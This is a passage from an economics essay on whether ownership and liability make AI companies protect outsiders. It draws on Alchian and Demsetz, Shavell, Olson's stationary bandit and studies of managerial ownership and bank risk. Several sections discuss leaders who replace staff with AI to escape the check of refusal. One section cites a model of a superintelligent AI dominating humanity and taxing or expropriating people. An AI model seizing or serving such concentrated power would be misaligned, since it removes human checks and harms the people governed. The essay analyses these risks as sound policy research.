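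For example, suppose the chance of an accident at care level x is p(x) = 1/(10 + x), which is 10 per cent without any care, and the harm is 4,900. The best level of care is then 60, which cuts the chance to 1.4 per cent. The company's choice depends on its assets and on the law. Under strict liability, it owes compensation for any accident it causes, while under a negligence rule it owes nothing if it took proper care.

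| Company's assets | Care under strict liability | Chance of an accident | Care under a negligence rule | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| 225 | 5 | 6.7% | 5 | 6.7% |
| 1,600 | 30 | 2.5% | 60 | 1.4% |
| 4,900 | 60 | 1.4% | 60 | 1.4% |

With assets of 225, a sole owner spends 5 on care and reduces the risk by a third. A manager on a fixed salary has no direct financial reason to spend even that. Ownership therefore gives outsiders some protection, but only to the extent that an accident that hurts them would also hurt the owner. The owner still saves money by not guarding against harm that would fall only on outsiders.

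The negligence rule does better at 1,600 because the company can avoid liability by spending 60 on care. Under strict liability, its cheapest plan costs 70: 30 for care and an expected loss of 40, from a 2.5 per cent chance of losing 1,600. But a court can apply the negligence rule only if it knows what proper care is, and for a new AI system, perhaps nobody knows.

An owner's inability to pay can also defeat the original purpose of ownership, which was to make the monitor watch the team. Baliga and Sjöström (1998), in *Decentralization and Collusion*, analyse a building project where the builder can see how good the architect's plans are, but the client sees only whether the project succeeds. If success is worth 10 more than failure, the client could in effect sell the project to the builder, who would then bear the whole difference. Suppose the builder and the architect each dislike doing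 the work as much as losing 1, and the project has an 80 per cent chance of success if both do it. The builder could receive 4 after a success and pay the client 6 after a failure. That averages 2, enough to compensate both for their work, and gives the builder a strong reason to make the architect work. But a builder with no savings can't pay the 6, so the client can't use this contract.

Shavell considered several remedies for companies that can't pay, and most of them require somebody else to check the company. The state could require companies to insure against outsiders' losses, which few would do voluntarily because most of the premium would cover losses they would never have to bear. Fair insurance for the launch would cost 500 billion, far more than the 70 billion the company expects to gain, so it would cancel the launch. But compulsory insurance makes companies careful only if insurers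 can see how careful the companies are. Otherwise, a fully insured company has nothing at risk and may take less care than before. An insurer that promised 5,000 billion might also be unable to pay.

The state could instead require companies to have enough assets to pay for an accident before they may operate. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this may shut out firms that should be allowed to operate. In an earlier article, he gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage, but with such a low probability that the expected harm is only about $100,000. A firm that doesn't have millions might still gladly pay $100,000 for the right to operate. A requirement to hold enough assets to pay for the worst accidents that people fear from AI could exclude every company.

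Courts could also make shareholders or a parent company pay, which helps if they are rich and can control what the company does. Regulators could order specific precautions, but they need to know which ones work, and a company that obeys them still doesn't pay for the harm that remains. Prison can deter managers who have too little money to lose. Each of these remedies may be worthwhile, but none makes the owner's claim a substitute for an outside overseer.

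### When rival owners work too hard

In a footnote to their 1972 paper, Alchian and Demsetz described professional sport as a case in which owners need a higher authority even though none of them shirks. Spectators care how good a team is compared with its opponents, so a slightly better team can take much of the revenue. Each owner therefore spends more on training and players than the improvement is worth to everybody together. Alchian and Demsetz called this "reverse shirking".

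For example, if two teams divide revenue of 100 in proportion to what they spend on training, each owner will spend 25, receive half the revenue and keep 25. If both had spent 5, they would still have shared the revenue equally, but each would have kept 45. Neither can safely cut back alone, because if one spent 5, the other could spend 17 and keep about 60.

Alchian and Demsetz thought that a single owner of all the teams would avoid the waste. In practice, the teams form a league that limits what each may do, and a commissioner enforces the limits. The team owners give up some ownership rights and become more like franchise holders. So when owners compete in this way, there is another overseer above them, even in the theory that was supposed to end the regress of oversight.

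AI developers may face a similar temptation to hurry, even if all of them would prefer a slower race. The review *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026) reports that, under such competitive pressure, safety research receives much less money than the development of more capable systems. A race would likely produce this gap, but developers might neglect safety even without rivals.

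The comparison with sports leagues has limits. A better AI model is useful even if a rival's model is better still, which means that much of the spending is not wasted. Team owners bear most of the cost of their rivalry, which gives them a reason to set up a league. If an AI race mainly endangers outsiders, the companies have less reason to stop it. A league can also refuse to schedule matches against a team that breaks its rules, but an AI developer that stays out of an agreement can still sell its product.

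The commissioner may not be much of a higher authority either. Nonnenmacher and Gerard point out in *Who Should Own the League?* (2022) that the National Basketball Association is a cooperative of team owners, so its commissioner restrains the owners on their own behalf. Alchian and Demsetz warned that a league which prevents wasteful spending may also restrict competition for its members' profit. When Al Davis announced in 1980 that he would move his football team to Los Angeles, the National Football League tried to stop him, and a court upheld the claim that the league had violated antitrust law. AI companies that agreed to slow down might also agree to raise prices, which is a reason to treat such agreements with suspicion under competition law.

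### Power worth more than a dividend

So far the assumption has been that the owner wants only money. A person who controls the most powerful AI systems might also want to control a state, and could gain far more from that than from any dividend, because a ruler can tax every company rather than share in the profit of one. If a country produces $3,000 billion a year and its ruler takes a third, the ruler collects $1,000 billion and still has $200 billion left after spending $800 billion on officials, soldiers and public services. A founder who owns a tenth of a company that makes a profit of $100 billion receives $10 billion.

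Money is probably the smaller part of the attraction of ruling, since a founder with tens of billions of dollars can already buy almost anything that is for sale. A ruler can also escape prosecution, silence critics and decide how other people will live. Olson (1993) argued in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* that autocrats harm their societies more through their appetite for military power, international prestige and larger territories than through their palaces. The residual claim doesn't measure these private benefits of control.

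Most founders would still not try to seize power, because they would think it wrong and a failed attempt could lead to prison or death. But a person may also seek power out of fear that somebody worse will get it first. OpenAI's founders suspected both a rival and one another of wanting too much control.

A large stake restrains a controller who must sacrifice the company's money to gain power, because a bigger owner bears more of the cost. This restraint disappears if gaining power is also profitable. A company that gains influence over a government may win contracts and keep out competitors, and a larger stake then gives the controller more reason to seek power.

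### Staff who can refuse

Until now, anyone who wanted to misuse a company or a state has needed other people's help. Alchian and Demsetz relied on a version of this check when they wrote that a worker can "fire" the employer by leaving. Leaving can protect strangers as well as the worker. If engineers resign rather than build something dangerous, the owner has to offer higher wages, find replacements or give up the project. This gives the owner a financial reason to consider what the staff will tolerate, even when the staff want to protect people who have no dealings with the company.

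This check is stronger when a plan needs many helpers. If a plan needs 300 people, and each has a 1 per cent chance of refusing and exposing it, there is only about a 5 per cent chance that nobody will. If AI systems replace all but ten of them, that chance rises to about 90 per cent. These figures assume that people decide independently, but people influence one another. A whole group may obey out of fear, or one refusal may encourage others.

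A leader who replaces staff with AI systems no longer has to persuade people, share the proceeds with them or fear that they will go to the press. Developers can train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, which would restore part of the check that staff provided. But whoever controls the training could also decide what the systems refuse, so somebody would have to monitor that person.

Later writing has extended the argument beyond coups. Zershaaneh Qureshi reports Hadshar's view that power could become extremely concentrated without a dramatic end to democracy. Courts, elections and other checks developed over centuries to restrain people who work at human speed, and a small group with a vast AI workforce might get around them. The forum post *Extreme power concentration* points out that the danger would remain even if AI systems reliably did what their operators wanted, because it comes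 from needing fewer people. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether AI that controls dangerous weapons could leave room for human disobedience, and argues that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war in the past.

Concentrated power does not always lead to disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts disaster has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail. The loss of people who can refuse a leader's orders is a plausible reason for that failure, but courts, rival companies and voters might still stop the leader. Frontier AI companies also still employ many people who can resign.

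### The bandit who settles down

The best reply to these fears is that a selfish person with enough power may find it profitable to treat others well. Olson came across this idea in a study of a poor village in southern Italy, where a monarchist said that a king owns his country and so repairs what is broken, as a homeowner repairs faulty wiring. Alchian and Demsetz make almost the same argument about the owner of a firm.

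Olson thought the villager was partly right. In the 1920s, warlords controlled much of China and taxed its people heavily. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, was known for suppressing bandits and defeated a large roving band led by White Wolf. Most people under Feng apparently preferred him to the bandits, although he also took their money. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. A stationary bandit, who stays and keeps other thieves out, wants his victims to have something worth taking because he can come back every year. *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1998; first published in 1996) argues that such a ruler gains by limiting his theft and providing public goods.

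Suppose people work less as taxes rise, so that a country's output is 225(1 − t)² when the tax rate is t.

| Tax rate | Output | Ruler collects | Subjects keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 225 | 0 | 225 |
| 20% | 144 | 29 | 115 |
| One-third | 100 | 33 | 67 |
| 50% | 56 | 28 | 28 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ruler collects the most by taking a third. The subjects would be better off with lower taxes, but they keep 67 instead of nothing.

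A share of everyone's output also gives the ruler a reason to improve the country. A ruler who takes a third of all output will pay 10 for a canal that adds 45 to output, because taxes rise by 15. A canal that costs 10 and adds only 24 would benefit society, but the ruler won't build it because taxes would rise by only 8. Olson's rule is that a ruler keeps spending until the last dollar spent raises output by the reciprocal of the ruler's share, which is three dollars here.

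The same rule limits the harm a ruler will do. A ruler who takes a third of society's income will not seize an extra dollar if that would cost society more than three dollars. Someone with a smaller share is more dangerous. Olson calculated that a lobby whose members earn 1 per cent of a country's income has a reason to stop only when each dollar it gains costs society a hundred.

By Olson's argument, a sole owner who also ruled the outsiders and took a third of their income would cancel the AI launch. The outsiders' average loss of 500 would cost the owner about 167 in taxes, more than the 70 the company would gain. Any tax rate above 14 per cent would lead to the same decision. This assumes that the harm is lost taxable income; the death of a retired person who paid no tax, for example, would cost the owner nothing.

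On this reasoning, owners neglect outsiders because their claim covers too little of the world. But giving one person a claim on everyone's income would also give that person the power to collect it. Olson thought a democratic majority would usually behave better than an autocrat because its members live partly on what they earn in the market. If the majority earns a third of the country's income and collects another third in taxes, it loses a dollar of revenue and a dollar of earnings when a tax increase reduces output by three dollars, whereas an autocrat would lose only the revenue. McGuire and Olson prove that a majority that earns a large enough share of market income will take nothing from the minority.

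### When restraint stops paying

A stationary bandit restrains himself only if he expects to stay. A factory worth 100 might pay 10 a year in tax. Ignoring interest, a ruler who expects to stay for twenty years will collect 200 by leaving it alone. One who expects to lose power in five years will collect only 50, so he gains more by seizing the factory. Olson concluded that an autocrat with no reason to care about the future becomes a roving bandit again. He thought this was why subjects could sincerely wish their king a long life, and why hereditary monarchy might be better for them than an uncertain succession. An AI leader who expected a rival to overtake the company within months might have a similarly short horizon.

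Fear of losing power can also make a ruler reject improvements that would increase output. A ruler who takes a third of output would make a net gain of 10 from a road that costs 10 and adds 60 to output. But if the road also helped opponents organise and raised the chance of an overthrow by 5 percentage points, a ruler who valued office at 400 would expect to lose 20, more than the gain, and wouldn't build it. Olson pointed out that an absolute ruler can't tolerate an independent body strong enough to choose the next ruler, because that body could also remove the present one. The ruler's promises are unreliable because there is likewise no independent judge who can enforce them.

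The English East India Company is a useful test because it governed parts of India while trading there for profit. Adam Smith observed in *The Wealth of Nations* (excerpt reproduced by The Victorian Web) that the company's interests as a ruler and as a merchant were directly opposed. It should have wanted Indian goods to sell for as much as possible, because prosperous subjects would yield more revenue for their ruler. But as a merchant it wanted to buy those goods cheaply and sell them at a high price in Europe, so it tried to keep out other buyers and sometimes reduced what its subjects produced.

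Suppose that excluding competitors added 30 to the company's trading profit but reduced taxable output by 120. If the company took a third of output as revenue, it would lose 40, so a ruler who counted both profit and revenue would let the competitors in. Smith thought that the company's merchants almost inevitably preferred the small, temporary profit of a monopolist to the large, permanent revenue of a sovereign. They had the kind of stake that Olson thought would restrain a ruler, but they still thought like traders. In another extract on The Victorian Web, Smith called such companies "destructive to those which have the misfortune to fall under their government".

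According to *Adam Smith on the Wretched Spirit of Monopoly*, Smith objected both to the East India Company's monopoly and to its combination of economic and political power. He noticed that some people bought the company's shares mainly for the vote, which gave them influence over appointments in India, and that these shareholders might care little whether the territory prospered. An AI company that acquired political power would also have customers, investors and competitors to think about, and could use its power to protect its business. A single proprietor would avoid the problem of indifferent shareholders, but Leopold II's rule over the Congo Free State suggests that sole ownership is not much of a safeguard.

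A more serious difficulty for Olson's argument is that a stationary bandit protects people because they produce things he can tax. Olson observed that hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep captives, who couldn't produce enough beyond their own needs to cover the cost of guarding them. Advanced AI could put ordinary people in a similar position. If a person produces 30 a year and the ruler takes a third, the ruler collects 10 and still profits after spending 6 on that person's health, schooling and safety. If competition from AI reduces the value of that person's work to 9, the ruler collects only 3 and loses money on the same services. The ruler still has a large stake in the country's output, but machines now produce most of it.

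*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, compares this future to life in oil states. It argues that governments which don't depend on their citizens' work lose the incentive to look after them, and that most citizens of countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have used oil money to pay for public jobs, health care and subsidies. Their rulers may do this out of generosity or to avoid unrest. The second motive would weaken if AI systems could do the work of police and soldiers, because unrest would then be less of a threat.

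*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) applies Olson's argument to an AI that dominates humanity and can trade with people, tax them or take everything they have. In the model, people produce zinc, and they produce less after the AI has taken everything. An AI that values future zinc may therefore prefer to tax them and leave them enough to keep working. But it never prefers fair trade to taxation, and it has no reason to leave them anything if it can produce the zinc more cheaply itself.

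## Does holding the profit make people monitor better?

Alchian and Demsetz expected a monitor who holds the residual claim to watch a team more closely than one who doesn't. Fama thought career concerns could keep even salaried managers careful. Researchers have looked for the effect of a residual claim in a laboratory, in fast-food restaurants, on Chinese farms and in large listed companies. The effect is much easier to find in small groups than in large companies.

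### Hiring a monitor in the laboratory

In *Monitoring in Teams*, Grosse, Putterman and Rockenbach (2011) recreated Alchian and Demsetz's firm in a small experiment and let the workers vote on whether to hire a monitor. According to a 2008 draft of the paper, they put 180 students at the University of Erfurt into anonymous groups of six, each with five workers and one specialist monitor.

In every round, each of the five workers received 10 tokens and chose how many to put into a joint project. The experimenters tripled whatever went in and, if nobody monitored, divided it equally among the workers. A worker got back only 0.6 tokens for each token put in, so a selfish worker would put in nothing. But if all five put in everything, each ended the round with 30 tokens instead of 10.

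Monitoring made it possible to pay workers according to what they contributed. Under peer monitoring, each worker could buy one unit of monitoring for one token. If enough workers did so (two in some groups, four in others), half of the proceeds were divided in proportion to contributions, and each token contributed returned 1.8 tokens to the worker who contributed it. If all five bought a unit, all of the proceeds were divided this way, and each token returned 3. Under specialist monitoring, the specialist alone decided how many units to buy and took a quarter of the team's output.

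Each group played five rounds without monitoring and five with each kind of monitoring. It then voted three times, each time choosing the kind for the next five rounds. Because the specialist was expensive, a worker in a team where everyone contributed fully earned 22.5 tokens with a specialist, compared with 29 or 30 with peer monitoring. But peer monitoring could fail if too many workers left others to pay for it, and then selfish workers would earn only about 10 tokens.

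In the 24 groups where monitoring cost workers and specialists the same, the specialist won one of 72 votes. After the votes, workers bought enough peer monitoring in 93 per cent of rounds. Many paid for it even when the team probably had enough without them, though doing so cost them only one token.

In the rounds before the votes, when groups had to try both kinds of monitor, specialists bought enough monitoring only 82.5 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for workers. This is hard to reconcile with the theory, because a specialist who spent 2 or 4 tokens on monitoring could receive 37.5 from a team that contributed fully.

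Workers turned to the specialist when monitoring each other became more expensive. In six more groups, a unit of monitoring cost workers three tokens but the specialist still only one. The specialist won 11 of the 18 votes. The groups that kept peer monitoring still bought enough of it in almost 90 per cent of rounds, and earned more than those that hired the specialist.

Grosse and colleagues then ran eight groups under conditions closer to those Alchian and Demsetz feared, where a selfish worker would never gain by paying to monitor. Workers put in an average of 3.7 tokens without monitoring, 5.2 with peer monitoring and 6.5 with the specialist, who now took a fifth of the output. Only one group chose the specialist in the first vote. Peer monitoring then declined, and four groups chose the specialist in the second vote and five in the third. The groups moved toward the specialist, as the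 theory predicted, but this took special conditions, since small changes to the costs made the free-rider problem disappear.

The experiment can't show how much the specialist's share of the output mattered, because Grosse and colleagues never tried a specialist on a fixed salary. They also changed the share only once, from a quarter to a fifth, and changed other things at the same time. When monitoring was cheap, a much smaller share should have been enough. A fully productive team made 150 tokens, so 3 per cent of its output would have covered the 4 tokens a specialist might need to spend. This suggests that a monitor's stake needs to be large compared with the effort of monitoring, but may be far smaller than the whole residual.

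The specialist's job was also easier than a real boss's and harder to abuse, because monitoring always revealed the truth. A specialist could not accuse anyone falsely or favour a friend.

Other experiments also suggest that people will monitor each other without a boss. Nicklisch, Putterman and Thoeni let players pay to find out what others had contributed to a common project. Most of those who paid went on to punish people who hadn't cooperated, and the groups did significantly better as a result. In a field experiment in Nepal, *Endogenous Institutions a network experiment* (2023), groups of three socially close people were 40 percentage points less likely to choose a monitor than groups who weren't close. Letting a group vote on monitoring, rather than imposing it, raised cooperation by up to 22 per cent, but only among people who weren't close.

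Grosse and colleagues cite similar evidence from real firms. In several studies, worker-owned and profit-sharing firms got above-average effort with fewer supervisors than average. Like the workers in the laboratory, the workers in these firms are residual claimants themselves, so the results support the idea that people who share in the output have a reason to monitor. But the results count against Alchian and Demsetz's further assumption that a team usually does better when one central monitor holds the whole residual.

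### Restaurants and farms

Fast-food chains provide a natural comparison because the food and the work are much the same in franchised and company-owned restaurants, but franchisees hold most of the residual claim while company managers usually don't. Using two sets of data, Krueger (1991), in *Ownership, Agency, and Wages*, found that company-owned restaurants paid assistant and shift managers 9 per cent more than franchised ones did, and full-time crew 2 per cent more.

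Higher pay can substitute for supervision. Suppose a worker gains 10 by slacking and loses the job if caught. If a watchful owner catches half of all slackers, the job has to be worth at least 20 more than the worker's next best option to deter slacking. If a less attentive manager catches only a quarter, it has to be worth at least 40 more. The working paper *Ownership, Agency and Wages* also found that pay rose faster with length of service at company-owned restaurants. This fits the same explanation, since workers who expect a rise have more to lose if fired.

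This is indirect evidence, because Krueger measured pay and inferred the monitoring. A franchisee also keeps any money saved on wages, and so may bargain harder than a salaried manager. The chains also decide which restaurants to franchise. If they keep busy city restaurants for themselves, wages there might be higher for reasons unrelated to supervision. The crew's pay gap is small, at 2 per cent, perhaps because even a salaried manager can easily see whether someone is frying chips.

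China's farm reforms were a much larger change. Under collective farming, village production teams worked the land together and shared the proceeds, so a household kept little of what its extra work produced. Under the household responsibility system, each family farmed its own plot and kept what remained after meeting its obligations to the state. Sun and Chen's *Measuring the Effects of Decollectivization on China's Agricultural Growth* reports that about 1 per cent of production teams had switched by the end of 1979 and 98 per cent by the end of 1983.

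In *Rural Reforms and Agricultural Growth in China*, Lin (1992) used provincial data to separate the effect of ending collective farming from the effects of other reforms. Lin attributed about half of the growth in farm output between 1978 and 1984 to this change, which made land, labour and other inputs more productive. Higher state crop prices also helped, mainly by encouraging farmers to use more inputs. Other market reforms had very little effect.

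Half of a country's agricultural growth is a very large effect, but the exact share is uncertain because nearly all the teams switched within four years, which left little time to compare places that had switched with places that hadn't. Better seeds were also spreading, and an analysis that didn't fully account for them would overstate the reform's effect.

The reform is also only a partial test of Alchian and Demsetz's argument. China broke up the teams rather than giving each team's leader the residual and a reason to supervise the other households. Most farmers then worked for themselves or with their families and needed much less monitoring. The reform is therefore strong evidence that people work harder when they keep the proceeds, but weaker evidence that keeping the proceeds makes them monitor others better.

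### Managers' shares in large companies

In a large company, each person's output is hard to measure, so researchers usually look at the company's value. A common measure is Tobin's Q, the market value of a company divided by what it would cost to replace its physical assets. A company with a Q of 1.2 is worth 20 per cent more than it would cost to replace its buildings, machines and inventory. The difference might come from good management, but also from patents, a famous brand or a monopoly.

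Morck, Shleifer and Vishny (1988), in *Management Ownership and Market Valuation*, compared Q with the board of directors' ownership share in 371 of the 500 largest American industrial firms in 1980. The average Q was 0.85. After allowing for industry, size, debt, research and advertising, they found that Q rose, fell and then rose again as the board's share increased.

| Board's share | Firms | Change in Q for each extra percentage point | Q compared with a board that owns nothing |
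|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 217 | +0.062 | +0.31 at 5% |
| 5% to 25% | 102 | −0.016 | about the same at 25% |
| Over 25% | 52 | +0.008 | +0.31 at 65% |

Morck and colleagues explained this with two opposing forces. Directors with more shares lose more when the company wastes money, so larger stakes should raise the company's value. But larger stakes also make directors harder to remove, so they can run the company to suit themselves. According to earlier research they cite, nobody had completed a hostile takeover of a firm whose insiders owned more than 30 per cent. Once directors own 25 per cent, they may already be so secure that owning more mainly improves their incentives.

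Voting power alone can't explain why value starts to fall at 5 per cent, because a stake that small seldom controls a company. Morck and colleagues thought larger stakes tended to come with other sources of power, such as being the founder. When a member of the founding family was one of the two top officers, Q was 0.15 lower among firms incorporated before 1950 but 0.47 higher among younger firms, perhaps because founders are most useful early on.

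They also looked separately at the directors other than the two top officers. This is a closer test of the theory, since monitoring the officers is one of those directors' main jobs. Value followed the same pattern as these directors' stake grew, with Q rising by about 0.04 for each percentage point up to 5 per cent. But this estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance with much confidence.

Other researchers have found different turning points. McConnell and Servaes (1990), in *Additional Evidence on Equity Ownership and Corporate Value*, studied a larger sample, including 1,173 firms in 1976. Firm value rose until insiders owned between 40 and 50 per cent of the shares, then fell. Himmelberg, Hubbard and Palia (1999), in *Understanding the determinants of managerial ownership*, describe another study, of 142 firms, in which value rose as insider ownership increased to 1 per cent, fell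 between 1 and 5 per cent, rose between 5 and 20 per cent, and fell above that. If ownership had a strong and simple effect on monitoring, these curves should look more alike.

The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. Morck and colleagues estimate that, for a company whose assets would cost 1 billion dollars to replace, the first 5 per cent of ownership goes with an extra 310 million dollars in market value. They thought this was too large to come from better incentives alone. Successful companies may also give their managers more shares, in which case the success comes before the ownership.

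### Ownership is itself chosen

The general problem is that ownership isn't assigned at random. Demsetz argued in 1983 that founders and investors choose an ownership structure to suit the business. A sole owner-manager works best when the workers' tasks are easy to monitor and the owner can fund the business alone and run it well. Other businesses do better with partners or thousands of shareholders, even if this makes monitoring worse, because they gain more from cheaper capital or better managers.

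Suppose one company is easy for outsiders to watch and another is hard. A large stake improves a manager's incentives, but someone with most of their wealth in one company will also want higher pay or avoid sensible risks.

| | Worth if managers own 1% | Worth if managers own 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to watch | **100** | 95 |
| Hard to watch | 70 | **90** |

Each company chooses the managers' stake that makes it worth more, shown in bold. Cutting the stake at the second company from 20 per cent to 1 would reduce its value from 90 to 70. But the second company is worth less than the first, which has a smaller stake, so a researcher who compares the two may wrongly conclude that managers' ownership does harm.

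The error can also go the other way. Himmelberg and colleagues give the example of a company whose value is mostly in assets like software or know-how. Outsiders find it hard to see how managers use such assets, so the managers need a large stake. The company will also have a high Q, because its market value includes the know-how but the cost of its physical assets does not. Large stakes would then go with high Q even if they had no effect on it.

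Demsetz and Lehn (1985), in *The Structure of Corporate Ownership*, tested whether ownership adapts in this way. They studied 511 large American companies, in which the five largest shareholders together owned between 1 and 87 per cent of the shares, and 25 per cent on average. Ownership was more concentrated in companies with unpredictable results, where it is hard to tell bad management from bad luck and a watchful owner can do more good. It was less concentrated in larger companies, which cost more to buy, and in regulated ones, where the regulator does some of the monitoring.

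They found no significant relationship between concentrated ownership and profit from 1976 to 1980. This is what they expected if shareholders had already chosen sensibly, because companies would accept scattered owners only when something else made up for the weaker monitoring. The result therefore can't show whether owners matter a great deal or hardly at all.

Morck and colleagues argued that Demsetz and Lehn had missed the relationship by looking for a straight line, and they too found no relationship when they fitted a straight line to their own data. Demsetz and Villalonga (2001) replied that Morck and colleagues had ignored that ownership is chosen. Both criticisms seem fair, since a curve can fit the data better than a line without showing what causes what.

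Demsetz and Lehn also found that some owners want more than money. The five largest shareholders of a media company together owned about 13 percentage points more of it than those of an otherwise similar company, and nearly all of the difference came from families and individuals. Demsetz and Lehn suggested that such owners enjoy influencing public opinion. They noted that the share prices of Disney, Gulf and Western and Chock Full O'Nuts rose by 25, 42 and 22 per cent shortly after the deaths of their dominant owners. Investors apparently thought these men had been running the companies to suit themselves. Walt Disney, for instance, had kept many of the company's films off television. Three chosen examples prove little, but they resemble the case of Henry Ford.

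Himmelberg and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by comparing each company with itself in other years. This removes the effect of lasting differences between companies, which usually include how hard they are to watch. They chose 600 American companies at random and followed them from 1982 to 1992, by which time mergers and other changes had reduced the number to 330.

When they compared different companies in the usual way, Q rose by about 0.047 for each percentage point that managers and directors owned, up to 5 per cent. When they compared each company with itself over time, the rise shrank to 0.008, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They concluded that the data did not show that changes in managers' ownership affect a company's performance.

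Ownership could still affect performance. The margin of error around 0.008 runs from about −0.03 to +0.04, so it includes effects nearly as large as the original one. Managers' stakes also tend to change slowly, so there are few changes to compare with performance. Using another statistical method, Himmelberg and colleagues found some evidence that ownership improves performance, but they called it tentative.

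The old result has not reappeared in a larger sample. *Why are firms with more managerial ownership worth less?* (Fabisik, Fahlenbrach and colleagues, 2021) used more than 50,000 annual observations of companies from 1988 to 2015 and found that, overall, companies whose managers owned larger stakes were worth less. Among larger companies, like those in the earlier studies, value rose with managers' ownership, but by less and less as their stakes grew.

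Fabisik and colleagues explain both patterns by the companies' histories. When a public company does well, more people trade its shares, so its managers can sell theirs more easily. It then has a high value and managers with small stakes. Struggling companies have low values and managers who still hold shares that are hard to sell. On this account, success reduces managers' ownership, so the negative relationship between ownership and value doesn't show that large stakes make managers worse.

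### Where the evidence is strong

The case for the residual claim is strongest for small groups that make something they can easily measure. Chinese farmers produced much more when they kept the proceeds, and students in the laboratory worked harder and monitored each other when they shared the output. The restaurant evidence also supports the case, but less clearly. This evidence doesn't show that one person has to hold the whole claim. The laboratory groups usually did better by sharing it, and turned to a specialist only when monitoring each other became too costly or started to break down.

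Researchers have not reliably shown that giving managers or directors of large corporations a bigger stake makes them better monitors. It may do so, since even the best comparisons don't rule out a worthwhile effect. But the idea that a large stake will discipline the head of a large company rests mostly on theory. All of these studies measured success by effort, output, pay, profit or market value, so a company that became more valuable by harming outsiders would have counted as a success.

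## Do owners restrain risks that fall on others?

To find out whether owners protect outsiders, researchers have to measure the danger itself rather than the company's value, for example by looking at risky lending, toxic waste or deaths. The most informative studies compare people who would gain about the same amount from a risk but have different amounts to lose.

### Large stakes in banks

Banks are a good first example because most of their money is borrowed, including from ordinary depositors. Like other owners who take risks with borrowed money, a bank's shareholders may favour risks whose worst outcomes would mostly hurt the lenders, or taxpayers if the government rescues the bank.

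In *Bank Governance, Regulation and Risk Taking* (2009), Luc Laeven and Ross Levine compared banks in dozens of countries and found that those with more powerful shareholders took more risk. They measured risk by how far a bank's profits would have to fall, relative to their usual variation, to use up its capital. A shareholder with other investments has less reason to be cautious than a salaried manager who would lose the job if the bank failed. Laeven and Levine also found that the same regulation could make one bank safer and another riskier, depending on how concentrated its ownership was. Investors who like risk may choose to buy large stakes in risky banks, which could explain part of the link between powerful shareholders and risk.

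Bank chiefs usually have far more of their wealth in one bank than an outside investor does, so a large stake might make them careful. Fahlenbrach and Stulz tested this on 95 American banks in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2010). At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options worth $35.6 million. The chiefs of two banks that did not survive 2008 as independent companies held far more. James Cayne of Bear Stearns had more than $1 billion, and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers had more than $900 million.

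Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured each chief executive's incentive by the dollars he or she would gain if the bank's value rose by 1 per cent. They compared this with shareholders' returns from July 2007 to December 2008, allowing for the bank's size and some other differences. When the incentive was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between banks, returns were 9.6 percentage points lower. The percentage of the bank the chief executive owned had no clear relationship with returns. Neither did cash bonuses, once the comparison allowed for other differences between the banks.

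Chief executives who knew they were gambling with other people's money would have had reason to sell their own shares before the crash. More than three-quarters of the chief executives reported no sales, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no sign that any had secretly insured their holdings. The average loss on their shares was $31.5 million, and the median was $5.1 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz thought the executives had probably taken risks they expected to benefit shareholders, including themselves.

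This evidence comes from a single crisis, and the stakes were not randomly assigned. It also measures shareholders' losses, which are only a rough guide to losses among depositors and the public. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a large personal stake is enough to make a bank's leader cautious.

A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a bank's chief executive holds 35.6 million dollars of its shares and expects a strategy to raise the share price by 2 per cent, with a one in a hundred chance of wiping out the whole holding. The likely gain is about 700,000 dollars and the expected loss only 356,000, so the strategy looks worthwhile unless the chief executive is very averse to risk. If the real chance of disaster is one in ten, the expected loss is 3.56 million, but the fear of losing money won't restrain a chief executive who doesn't recognise how large the risk is.

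### Bankers who married before and after a law

A better test would change what bankers could lose without changing what their banks could earn. Marriage laws in nineteenth-century New England came close to doing this. Traditionally, a husband gained control of much of his wife's property, so his creditors could often take it. New laws protected a wife's property if the couple married after the change. A banker's wedding date therefore affected how much of the family's wealth was at risk.

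Bankers' own wealth mattered more then than it does now, because shareholders of a failed bank could lose more than they had invested. Suppose a banker had 20,000 dollars and his wife had 30,000. If creditors could take both fortunes, he could lose up to 50,000 dollars. If the law protected his wife's property, he could lose only 20,000, but his gain from a successful gamble would be the same.

*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) used these laws to compare banks between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers had married after a law took effect borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the Long Depression of 1873 to 1878.

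Bankers who married later may have differed in other ways. They were probably younger, for example, and young men may take more risks. But the effects were largest for the bankers whose liability had fallen the most, which youth alone wouldn't easily explain. The government did not yet insure deposits, so depositors had good reason to watch their banks, but their vigilance evidently didn't make up for the managers' reduced fear of loss.

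The New England bankers knew that the law protected part of their families' wealth, whereas the chiefs of 2006 apparently did not realize how much danger they were in. The two studies are therefore compatible. Personal liability can make people more careful about dangers they understand, but even having a fortune at stake may do little to make them careful about a danger they have misjudged. That is a serious limitation for a technology as new as advanced AI.

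### Parent companies and toxic waste

Superfund, a 1980 US law, lets the Environmental Protection Agency make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. Cleaning up a site on the agency's priority list costs $43 million on average. Suppose a subsidiary with $10 million in assets is responsible for a site with that average cost. Its parent company loses $10 million if limited liability protects it, but the full $43 million if a court makes it pay for the cleanup.

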